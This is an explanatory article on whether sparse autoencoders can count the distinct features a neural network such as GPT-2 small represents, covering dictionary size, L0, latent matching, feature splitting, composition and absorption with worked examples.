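# Do sparse autoencoders show how many distinct states a neural network represents?

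## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what could it count?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal states of a larger one. It rebuilds the list of numbers that the larger network computes at some point as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary. The dictionary may hold anywhere from hundreds to millions of entries, many of which seem to have a meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) lists one that responds to percent signs and another that responds to adverbs of frequency such as "often". Since 2023, SAEs have been a central tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that a person can understand.

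A person chooses the length of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary before training starts, and a different choice gives a different dictionary. So we can't determine how many things the network represents from the length alone, although the two numbers would be equal if every entry stood for one such thing. Whether anything in the network fixes that number is an open question.

### From neurons to directions

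One example of a neural network is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Between one layer and the next, it holds a vector of 768 numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. Later layers work from these vectors, so they contain whatever the model represents about the text at that point.

A vector can be read one number at a time. In layers where single coordinates have a special role, researchers call them neurons, and early researchers in the field hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing. Some do, but others respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in an image classifier that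 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Counting neurons would count cat faces and car fronts as one unit.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. A *feature* is a property that the network itself is thought to represent, such as "this text is in French". The overlap causes little interference because most features are absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features seldom appear together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks trained on synthetic data do store features this way.

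*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the smallest case, in which a single number stores two on-or-off features as their difference. The number is 1 if only the first feature is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. Reading a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second gives the right answer unless both features are present and cancel to 0. If each feature appears independently with probability *p*, both appear together with probability *p*², which is very small for rare features.

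A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small therefore set no useful upper limit on the number of its features.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If features are overlapping directions, one can try to recover them by looking for directions from which a few at a time suffice to rebuild each activation. An SAE does this in two steps. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an encoder turns the activation *x* into a longer list of values *f*(*x*), most of them zero, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation of *x*:

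$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b*, and the function σ keeps the values from going negative and sets many of them to zero. Each entry of the dictionary is called a *latent*. It has a row of the encoder, which determines when the latent fires (takes a value above zero) and how strongly, and a column of the decoder, which is the direction the latent adds when it fires. A latent is part of the SAE and may or may not match a feature, which is part of the network. Using one word for both causes a good deal of confusion.

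Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activation. The second is a penalty for using latents, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose, as an invented example, that activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The encoder rows are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, 2), with offsets 0, 0 and −6, and the decoder offset is zero. For the activation (3, 4), the first latent gets 3 − 4 = −1, the second gets −6 + 4 = −2, and the third gets 3 + 8 − 6 = 5. Setting negative values to zero leaves (0, 0, 5). The decoder multiplies the third direction by 5 and returns (3, 4), so a single active latent reconstructs the activation exactly.

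Three times the first direction plus four times the second also reconstructs the activation (3, 4) exactly. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the latent values, it is 7λ for this description and 5λ for the one with a single latent, so the loss favours the single latent. If we delete the third latent from the dictionary and retrain the encoder, the best exact description has two active latents, even though the activation is the same. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether the activation contains one thing or two.

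SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The original kind uses the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and adds an *L1 penalty* equal to the sum of the values, as in the example. *TopK* SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest values for each activation. *JumpReLU* SAEs set a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each latent.

The later designs address a defect in the first. An L1 penalty depends on the size of the values as well as on which ones are nonzero, so it shrinks the values that remain nonzero. In the example, the loss is lowest when the third latent takes the value 5 − λ/2, which makes the rebuilt activation slightly too short. Designers also hold every decoder direction to length 1. Otherwise training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the values and doubling the length of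 every direction.

### Dictionary size, L0 and the number of states

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using 300 million tokens of web text and the same sparsity penalty each time. Only the dictionary size differed. In the table, *L0* is the average number of latents active on one token, and the third column shows L0 divided by the dictionary size.

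| Dictionary size | L0 | Share of latents active | Mean squared error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.6% | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.4% | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 0.71% | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 0.36% | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 0.17% | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 0.09% | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.04% | 1.14 |

The dictionary size grows 128-fold down the table, while L0 grows by about a quarter. The two numbers measure different things, and neither measures GPT-2 small alone. Leask and colleagues chose the dictionary size. L0 depends on the penalty they chose, and in a TopK SAE it would be *k*. The last row therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 small represents 98,304 things, about 44 of them at any moment.

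The third quantity, and the one of interest, is the number of *content-bearing states*, meaning states of the network that represent something and can be told apart from other such states. Nobody sets this number in advance. It could be larger than the dictionary size if the dictionary misses some of these states, or smaller if the SAE uses several latents to represent one thing. The latter happens in *feature splitting*, where a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones. There may also be no such number.

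Shi and colleagues conclude that the question "How many features does a model have?", from an earlier research agenda, needs restating before anyone can answer it. It could mean how many features a layer can represent, how many can be read back together, or how many the network can compute. They class a fourth number, dictionary size, as a training choice.

In their example of two features stored in one number, a reader with a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly when they are rare. The best linear reader leaves half the variance of each unexplained, however rare they are. So if "represented" means "recoverable with less than half the variance lost", the same number represents two features for the ReLU reader and none for the linear one. A count of represented features therefore has to specify the reader.

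### The hope of a complete list

Elhage and colleagues, who started this line of work, wanted to be able to show that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. Showing this requires a way to make claims about all of the network's parts, so they proposed to "identify and enumerate over all features". They defined a solution to superposition as any method that makes this enumeration possible. One of their three candidate strategies was to take an ordinary trained network and search for the feature directions afterwards, which is what SAEs came to do.

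In a network without superposition, each feature has its own neuron, so one can count features by counting neurons. One drawback they list of searching for features after training is that it is no longer easy to know how many there are.

They also had no settled definition of what to count, and they considered three. The first was that a feature is any function of the input, but then a mixture of "cat" and "car" would be as good a feature as either, which seems wrong. The second was that a feature is any property that humans can understand, but a network could well use properties that no human has thought of. They preferred the third, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. It also makes the count for an existing network depend on how a larger network that nobody has trained would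 behave.

A year later, Bricken and colleagues demonstrated an SAE in detail on a very small language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they examined a run with 4,096 most closely. They said they were agnostic about whether the network is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description made up afterwards, though they took the reappearance of similar features in different models as a sign that features have some existence of their own. The demonstration was impressive as a way of finding interpretable directions, but as a count of features it gave totals that differed by a factor of 256.

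Paulo and Belrose observe that hoping to enumerate a network's features seems to presuppose a unique and objective way to decompose the network into them. Leask and colleagues make this presupposition precise by calling a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is only one such set, it leaves nothing out, and none of its members can be divided into further units.

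Only a canonical set, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic, has a length that one could report as *the* number of units. If a set is unique and atomic but incomplete, its length is only a lower bound. If some of its members are compounds, the length may be too high, because "blue", "square" and "blue square" would count as three units when two are enough. If several different sets serve equally well, each may give a different total.

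SAEs have many uses that don't depend on knowing how many states a network represents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies in which researchers use SAEs to inspect what a model represents, predict or diagnose its outputs, trace dependencies inside it, steer its behaviour and improve document retrieval. Simpler methods often do as well or better. On one benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, a direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart scored 42.3, but the two used different layers, so the gap may not be due to the SAE alone.

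Lamsiyah and colleagues insist on separating whether a latent is useful from whether it recovers the right structure. A latent can steer a model well without being one of the model's own units, and a poor steering score does not show that a latent is spurious. Shi and colleagues find that very large dictionaries are now feasible to train but do not yet provide a reliable list of a model's features.

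### What a count needs

Before counting the books in a library, a librarian has to know whether a novel in three volumes is one book or three, and whether two copies of the same novel are one book or two. The first question needs a rule for what makes *one* unit, and the second needs a rule for when two units are the *same*. Philosophers have argued over both rules for minds as well as for books. With SAEs, people usually count each latent as one unit without stating that rule. The problem is that the same activation can then count as one unit or two depending on which latents are available, as (3, 4) did earlier.

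The second rule has received more attention because researchers need it to compare two SAEs. The latents of an SAE have no inherent order. Paulo and Belrose note that shuffling them, encoder rows and decoder columns together, produces an SAE that computes exactly the same function although its weights look quite different. Researchers must therefore decide which latent in one SAE corresponds to which in the other before they can compare the two.

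Current practice decides by direction. For two decoder directions *d* and *d′*, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert d'\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If it reaches a cutoff, often 0.7, the two latents count as the same. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which sounds generous. In 768 dimensions it is less generous than it sounds: two directions drawn at random there typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a match at 0.7 is never luck. It does leave a lot of room for difference, all the same. A direction of length 1 that only just passes has about half of its squared length lying outside the direction it supposedly duplicates.

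Researchers commonly apply the cutoff in two ways. *Nearest-neighbour matching* pairs each latent in the first SAE with the most similar latent in the second, and several latents can share the same partner. *One-to-one matching* gives every latent its own partner, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest average similarity.

Nearest-neighbour matching and one-to-one matching can give different counts. Suppose one SAE has two latents, 10 degrees to either side of a line, and another has one latent along the line and one perpendicular to it. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both latents of the first SAE with the latent along the line, so it counts two matches. One-to-one matching must pair one of them with the perpendicular latent, at a cosine of 0.17, so it counts only one match.

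This seems to happen rarely in trained SAEs of equal size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to SAEs that differed only in their *seed*, the number that sets the random starting weights. The two sets of matched latents overlapped by 97.8%. Paulo and Belrose, who prefer one-to-one matching and also require the encoder directions to agree, found that the choice of method hardly changed the fraction of latents they counted as shared.

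The cutoff is a more serious problem. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 by adding latents from the 1,536-entry SAE to the 768-entry one and measuring the error. Latents with no counterpart above 0.7 tended to reduce the error, which suggests that they added something new, while latents with a closer counterpart tended to increase it. When the researchers repeated the test on two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, the dividing line was about 0.4. The cutoff is therefore an empirical rule of thumb for a particular pair of dictionaries, made for sorting latents by their effect on reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues use it for a somewhat different purpose, to test whether a latent has reappeared.

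In the invented dictionary, the count depends on the cutoff. The third direction, (0.6, 0.8), has a cosine of 0.6 with the first and 0.8 with the second. At a cutoff of 0.9, the dictionary contains three distinct units. At 0.7, the third counts as the same as the second, which leaves two. At 0.4, the third counts as the same as both the first and the second, even though those two are perpendicular.

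If A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Otherwise, we can't sort things into units and count them. The usual cosine threshold for treating two directions as the same, 0.7, breaks this rule. A direction halfway between two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it counts as the same as both, even though the two don't count as the same as each other.

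The flaw does little harm when measuring what fraction of one dictionary has a counterpart in another, but it matters when counting a total. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, pool the latents of many SAEs and remove duplicates greedily at a threshold of 0.7. If a procedure of this general kind keeps a direction only when it has not already kept a similar one, its total can depend on where it starts. Given two perpendicular directions and the one halfway between them, it keeps one direction if it starts with the middle one and two if it starts with either of the others.

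Direction may also be the wrong thing to compare. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare it with two other measures: whether the latents fire on the same inputs, and whether removing them changes the network's output in the same way. They prove that the latents' directions and the inputs they fire on do not constrain each other. Even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, two latents may have exactly the same direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have perpendicular directions.

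For example, one SAE could have a latent that adds a certain direction only in French text, while another SAE has a latent that adds the same direction only in German text. The two latents would count as one unit if we compared their directions, but as two if we compared their firing patterns.

For the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, Leask and colleagues report that above a cosine of 0.5, similarity in direction accounts for 87% of the variation in similarity of firing. Similarity in direction is therefore a reasonable substitute for similarity of firing among close matches. The choice of measure is most likely to change the total among looser matches, where the rule determines whether to count one unit or two.

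Suvorikova and colleagues match the latents of two dictionaries by degree instead of judging each pair a match or not. They give each latent a weight based on how strongly it fires on average, then distribute that weight over the latents of the other dictionary in the way that minimizes total dissimilarity. A latent might send 60% of its weight to one latent and 40% to another. This describes how two dictionaries differ better than a list of pairs does, because it can show that a latent has split in two. It doesn't give a number of units, because it sets no threshold for how much weight one latent must send to another for the two to count as the same unit.

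## What happens when the dictionary grows?

Researchers saw latents split almost as soon as they could compare SAEs of several sizes. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues looked at latents that respond to base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. They called this *feature splitting*.

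One of the three latents fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third made no sense at first, but it fired strongly on "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, and it turned out to fire on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The digit latent also gave digits much less weight as the next token. The model's tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into a single token, so a token made of one digit is a sign that the next token is not a digit. The split therefore followed a difference in what the model predicts as well as in the text.

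Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features". Many of these would sit in tight clusters, since features that lead to similar predictions should push the activation in similar directions. A dictionary too small to list every feature in a cluster would cover the cluster with one broader latent. On this view, dictionaries of different sizes describe the same features at different resolutions, so finding the correct number of features matters less than one might expect.

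Bricken and colleagues traced latents for mathematical and scientific prose through their dictionaries and found that latents at one size both split and merged to form the latents of the next. The dictionaries therefore don't form a tree in which each narrow latent comes from one broad latent. A narrow latent that comes from two broad ones must combine something from each, and a simple change of resolution doesn't explain that.

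### Stitching one dictionary into another

A larger dictionary could hold information that a smaller one missed, or it could describe the same information in finer detail. Leask and colleagues cite signs of both. In one of their examples, a large SAE has latents for individual chemical elements, which a smaller SAE lacked. They developed *SAE stitching* to sort a larger SAE's latents into those that add information and those that describe the same information in finer detail.

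The method works because the decoder sums one term for each active latent, so we can add a term from another SAE, or remove one, without retraining. Suppose an SAE uses one latent to reconstruct the activation (3, 4) exactly. Adding a near-copy of that latent changes the output to about (6, 8) and raises the squared error from 0 to about 25. If the SAE instead misses the second coordinate and returns (3, 0), the squared error is 16, and adding a latent that contributes (0, 4) reduces it to 0. Leask and colleagues call a latent *novel* if it adds missing information in this way, and a *reconstruction latent* if it overlaps with something the smaller SAE already represents.

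Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the latents in the larger SAE were sorted by direction instead. A latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity to its closest match in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

Novel latents can be added directly to the small SAE, but reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts there. To match them, Leask and colleagues link a latent in the small SAE to one in the large SAE whenever their cosine similarity exceeds the cutoff, and they swap each connected group as a whole. If a latent in the small SAE is linked to three in the large one, those three replace it.

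They started with the 768-latent SAE, added the novel latents of the 1,536-latent SAE one by one, and then swapped the groups, which turned the smaller SAE into the larger one. They repeated this up to 12,288 latents. L0 rose as they added novel latents and fell, on average, as they swapped, so the larger SAE uses fewer latents at a time for the shared material. The effect of the swaps on the error is less clear, because they report in the main text that swaps lower it on average and in an appendix that swaps generally raise it. Both could be true if a few swaps lower it by a lot.

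In the larger SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) had no close match in the 768-latent SAE. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's squared error is 0.59 higher than when it is inactive, while the larger SAE's is 0.29 higher. The pattern is similar on average across all 657, and adding the latents below the similarity cutoff to the smaller SAE cuts its error by almost 10%. SAEs of equal size had matches for 94% of their latents at the same cutoff, so the difference in size explains most of the mismatch.

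This is good evidence that the smaller dictionary is incomplete. The figure of 657 depends on the cutoff, but the drop in error is a direct measurement. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that about a third of the latents are novel when a dictionary doubles in size, and that the others cover familiar concepts more sparsely. In the GPT-2 pair, 879 latents in the larger dictionary cover the same concepts as the smaller dictionary's 768. The larger dictionary is therefore longer partly because it contains more information and partly because it uses more latents for the same concepts.

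Across all eight GPT-2 SAEs, the error falls from 2.72 to 1.14. The first doubling of the dictionary reduces the error by 18% and the last by 6%, so the returns diminish, but the error doesn't reach a plateau that would suggest the list of features is complete. The falling error doesn't show how many features remain to be found, because it would also keep falling if the extra latents only approximated known features better, for instance by tiling a curved surface more finely. The practical gap is smaller than the error suggests. If setting the activations to zero counts as losing all of GPT-2 small's predictive performance, the 768-latent SAE preserves 91.5% of it and the 98,304-latent SAE preserves 98.0%.

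### Six latents or nine

Some reconstruction latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once. Leask and colleagues explain this by *composition*, in which a latent combines several simpler ones. In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes, which makes nine possible inputs. If each colour and each shape has its own direction of length 1, and all six directions are perpendicular, the activation for a blue square is the blue direction plus the square direction, which has length √2, or about 1.41.

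| | Dictionary of six | Dictionary of nine |
|---|---:|---:|
| What each latent stands for | one colour or one shape | one coloured shape |
| Active latents per input | 2 | 1 |
| Their values | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all nine inputs exactly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is 0.59λ lower on every input for the dictionary of nine latents. The loss penalises the latents in use but not the length of the dictionary, so the three extra latents don't increase it. In a TopK SAE with *k* = 1, the dictionary of six must leave out either the colour or the shape, so the dictionary of nine has the lower loss. With *k* = 2, both dictionaries have the same loss.

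The network in this example represents six properties by construction. An SAE with nine latents would learn nine features, and none of them would be one of the six. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* makes the same point about trained models: an SAE can benefit from combining two features even when they are independent in the model. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports combined features of this kind in a toy model with two hidden dimensions.

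The gap between the two totals widens quickly as attributes are added. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if the SAE represents each colour and shape separately, and 100 if it represents each combination. Five attributes with ten values each need 50 or 100,000. No SAE in the GPT-2 series has room for that many combinations, so a real dictionary would probably contain single latents for common combinations and represent the rest with separate latents for each value.

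More generally, if the dictionary could grow without limit, an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty would reach its lowest loss with one latent for every direction in which an activation ever points. Such a dictionary is closer to a list of inputs than to a list of features. Because every decoder direction has length 1, the values of the active latents must add up to at least the length of the activation they reconstruct (ignoring the decoder offset), just as two sides of a triangle are together at least as long as the third. They add up to exactly that length only if every active latent points the same way as the activation. A single latent pointing that way therefore reconstructs the activation exactly with the lowest possible penalty.

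That is a problem for the conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return the true features. The problem lies in the objective, and a trained SAE may not show it, because the encoder may be unable to pick out so many directions and training may not find them. But Shi and colleagues describe a distribution of activations for which 1,000 randomly constructed latents already achieve a lower combined loss than the best possible pair, even though the random latents would not count as a discovery about the network.

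The feature count can level off as the dictionary grows, at least in small networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the worry that the count will keep rising to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. It tests this on small networks whose tasks limit how many meaningful features they can have. The networks had 64 hidden neurons and learned to judge whether the number of ones in certain groups of bits was odd or even. The SAEs ranged from half the size of the hidden layer to 16 times its size. The count levelled off with a penalty strength of 0.1 or more, though at 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. At 0.01 the count kept growing across every size tested.

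So a count can stabilise, at least in a simple network and at a suitable penalty. But someone has to choose the penalty, and according to the same work, absolute counts shift with the SAE's configuration and should be used only to compare networks. A stronger penalty also does not always bring the count closer to the right number. It curbed the growth in these networks, but in the colour and shape example the penalty causes the three surplus latents.

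*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) examines which latents are stable in a dictionary of a given size. It derives conditions for a local optimum, a dictionary that no small change can improve. Roughly, training recovers features reliably when switching one off leaves the range of the others unchanged. Blue and square meet this condition because an object that isn't blue can still be square or not. "Base64" and "digit in base64" don't meet it, because there are no digits in base64 without base64. Broad and narrow versions of one concept are therefore unstable together, which helps explain splitting and the related failure called absorption. The conditions cover only small changes at a fixed size, so a larger dictionary could still do better with compounds.

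### Taking latents apart

If "blue square" is a compound, its decoder direction should be a sum of a few simpler directions that other compounds share. Leask and colleagues looked for such parts by training a second SAE, which they call a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs rather than on the network's activations. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of the 2,304 *meta-latents* in its dictionary.

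The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. It breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. One for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

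To check such descriptions on a larger scale, they had the language model GPT-4o-mini write explanations of the latents and meta-latents. They then gave it the explanations of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick out that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. Sums of latents from small SAEs can therefore approximate latents in large ones, as composition predicts.

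Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in larger SAEs are often not atomic, and that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of atomic units. They advise choosing a size to suit the task.

### From divisible latents to composed features

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5% of a typical direction in 768 dimensions, so the shared structure is real. But almost half of the variance remains unexplained, and a latent is fully decomposed only if nothing is left over. The remainder could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists whose names start with E.

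The matching test doesn't settle this, because the four wrong answers were random latents. Someone could pick out an Einstein latent from latents for, say, percent signs and adverbs by knowing only that the answer relates to science. A harder test would use latents for other physicists as the wrong answers.

Stitching has a related weakness in its cutoff. In the example, "blue square" has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with both "blue" and "square", so it only just counts as a reconstruction latent at a cutoff of 0.7. If size is added as a third attribute, "large blue square" has a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each of its parts. It would count as novel at the same cutoff, although it contains nothing new. At 0.4, the cutoff Leask and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B, it would count as a reconstruction latent. Their error measurements suggest that most latents below the cutoff do add information,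 but some of the 657 could be compounds of this kind.

Even if a latent breaks down completely into other latents, it doesn't follow that the network builds the feature from those parts, because we can also build the parts from the wholes. We can make "blue square" by adding "blue" and "square". We can also recover "blue" by averaging "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", since the mixture of shapes that remains is the same for every colour and the decoder offset can cancel it. With three colours and three shapes, separate colour and shape latents make a smaller dictionary, six latents instead of nine, but a latent for each combination lets us describe each object with one latent instead of two. We can't tell from the geometry alone which set is basic.

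Similar features may also have similar decoder directions because they have similar effects, as Bricken and colleagues suggested. For example, several latents that fire on full stops may all raise the probability of a space and a capital letter. A meta-SAE would find a common component in these latents, but that component would reflect their shared effect and need not be part of what each latent represents. The Californian cities component of the Android latent also looks more like an association with Android than a part of the concept.

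The Einstein latent is therefore consistent with two accounts of GPT-2 small. The model may represent Einstein only as a combination of "scientist", "German", "famous" and so on, in which case counting the latent makes the total too high. Or the model may have a separate Einstein feature that always appears alongside the others, and the sparsest solution is a single latent that adds all their directions together. In that case, leaving the latent out would make the total too low. Non-atomic latents show that the size of the dictionary is an unreliable count, but not whether it is too high or too low.

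Changing the input also changes which latents are active. Turning a blue square into a red square replaces one of the two active latents in the dictionary of six, but the only active latent in the dictionary of nine. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) makes controlled changes to the meaning of natural text and finds that the set of active latents doesn't change correspondingly, although it behaves like a simple collection of features on synthetic inputs. The evidence is preliminary, as the paper says, but it counts against reading the active latents as a simple list of the properties present.

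If SAE training produces compounds, changing the training might reduce them. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE alongside a meta-SAE and penalised the SAE for every decoder direction that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. In GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents, this reduced the average tendency of latents to fire together by 7.5% and improved an automated interpretability score by 7.6%, but raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. Four other SAEs trained without the penalty already scored about 5% better than his baseline on latents firing together, so the reduction relative to those four would be nearer 2%, if he measured them in the same way.

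Levinson's examples also use a different idea of atomicity. In the ordinary SAE, one latent for the word "too" covered both "excessively" and "also", and the new SAE gave each sense its own latent. Those two senses are unrelated, whereas the parts of Einstein belong together. Levinson allows that "Einstein" may still be a good use of a dictionary entry. When he strengthened the penalty, latents fired together *more* often than in the baseline. He suspects that the penalty was forcing directions apart even where their similarity reflected real structure in the data.

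### Atomic for an explanation

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) define an atomic unit relative to a chosen way of explaining the model, rather than as atomic in itself. A unit is atomic if the explanation assigns credit to it directly, without dividing it further. For example, "Einstein" can be atomic in an explanation of how a model answers questions about physicists but divisible in an explanation of how it spells names. Zhang and Wang ask that units and concepts correspond one to one, that every concept has a unit, that no unit goes unused, and that only a few units are active at a time.

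An evaluation of more than 600 SAEs found a kind of surplus that meta-SAEs weren't designed to detect, called *feature sharding*, in which several latents add almost the same direction but fire in different contexts. In one SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times in the sample and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times, so their firing patterns make them look like two units.

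The two decoder directions, however, have a cosine of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active, both raised the score of the same target word by similar amounts, and the cosine between their overall effects on the output was 0.94. The pair therefore counts as two units by when they fire but close to one by what they do to the output. Similar pairs are also more common among the latents that contribute most to the total activation, where they do the most harm. Taking the median over all SAEs, a latent in the top quarter by contribution had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

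Zhang and Wang also say that an SAE with fewer latents than concepts must leave concepts out or make one latent cover several, while an SAE with more latents than concepts must leave some latents unused or have them duplicate others. It therefore seems possible to find the number of concepts by enlarging the dictionary until no concepts are missing or combined, and stopping before latents start to duplicate each other.

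The colour and shape example shows why the test can't work alone. The dictionary of six meets every requirement if the concepts are three colours and three shapes, but so does the dictionary of nine if the concepts are nine coloured shapes. None of its nine latents goes unused, and no two have a cosine above 0.5. The requirements therefore determine the right length only once someone has fixed the list of concepts. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that one could infer the true concepts of a real language model from an SAE only if the dictionary size were already close to the true number of concepts and the latents were at a level of detail that people can check.

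## Why does a feature fail to fire where it should?

A larger dictionary can also damage the broad latents it keeps. In *feature absorption*, a broad latent stops firing on some of the inputs it seems to be about because a more specific latent represents its direction there instead. For example, a latent for words that start with S might fire on hundreds of such words but not on "short", and someone who looked only at its strongest examples would miss the problem.

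Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure "absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the pressure for sparsity. It arises when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so "starts with S" is the *parent* feature and "short" is its *child*.

### Four features in fifty dimensions

Chanin and colleagues built a toy model with four features. Each feature is a direction of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, perpendicular to the other three. An activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. The first feature appears in 25% of activations and each of the others in 5%. When the features appeared independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly.

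The researchers then let the second feature (the child) appear only alongside the first (the parent), still in 5% of activations. The latents for the other two features stayed correct. But the parent's latent now fired only when the child was absent, and the child's latent added the parent's direction as well as its own.

If we ignore the two unrelated features and write *p* for the parent's direction and *c* for the child's, then 20% of activations equal *p*, 5% equal *p* + *c*, and the rest are zero.

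| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---:|---:|
| Latent values for *p* | parent 1 | parent 1 |
| Latent values for *p* + *c* | parent 1, child 1 | child 1.41 |
| Expected L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Expected L1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The child's activation is 1.41 because its decoder direction must have length 1 and *p* + *c* has length √2. Absorption therefore lowers the average L1 penalty by 0.03λ without increasing the reconstruction error.

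Chanin and colleagues also prove that the loss falls all the way from the first solution to the second, so training has no barrier to cross. They give the parent the encoder row *p* − δ*c* and the child the decoder direction *c* + δ*p*, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). For the activation *p* + *c*, the parent's latent takes the value 1 − δ and the child's takes 1. The decoder returns

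$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

whatever δ is, while the sum of the two values, 2 − δ, falls as δ rises. The proof doesn't hold decoder directions to length 1, so it overstates the saving and puts the final L1 at 0.25. With directions of length 1, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls throughout, from 2 to 1.41.

The "blue square" latent saved the same amount per input, but it needed a longer dictionary. Absorption doesn't need a longer dictionary because the child never appears without its parent, so a latent that adds the child's direction alone would be useless. The toy model has four features and its SAE has four latents, so the total is right even though two of the latents don't match their features.

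*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". After absorption, one latent stands for the word "short" and the other for words starting with S except "short". These two categories never occur together, so the instability between broad and narrow latents disappears.

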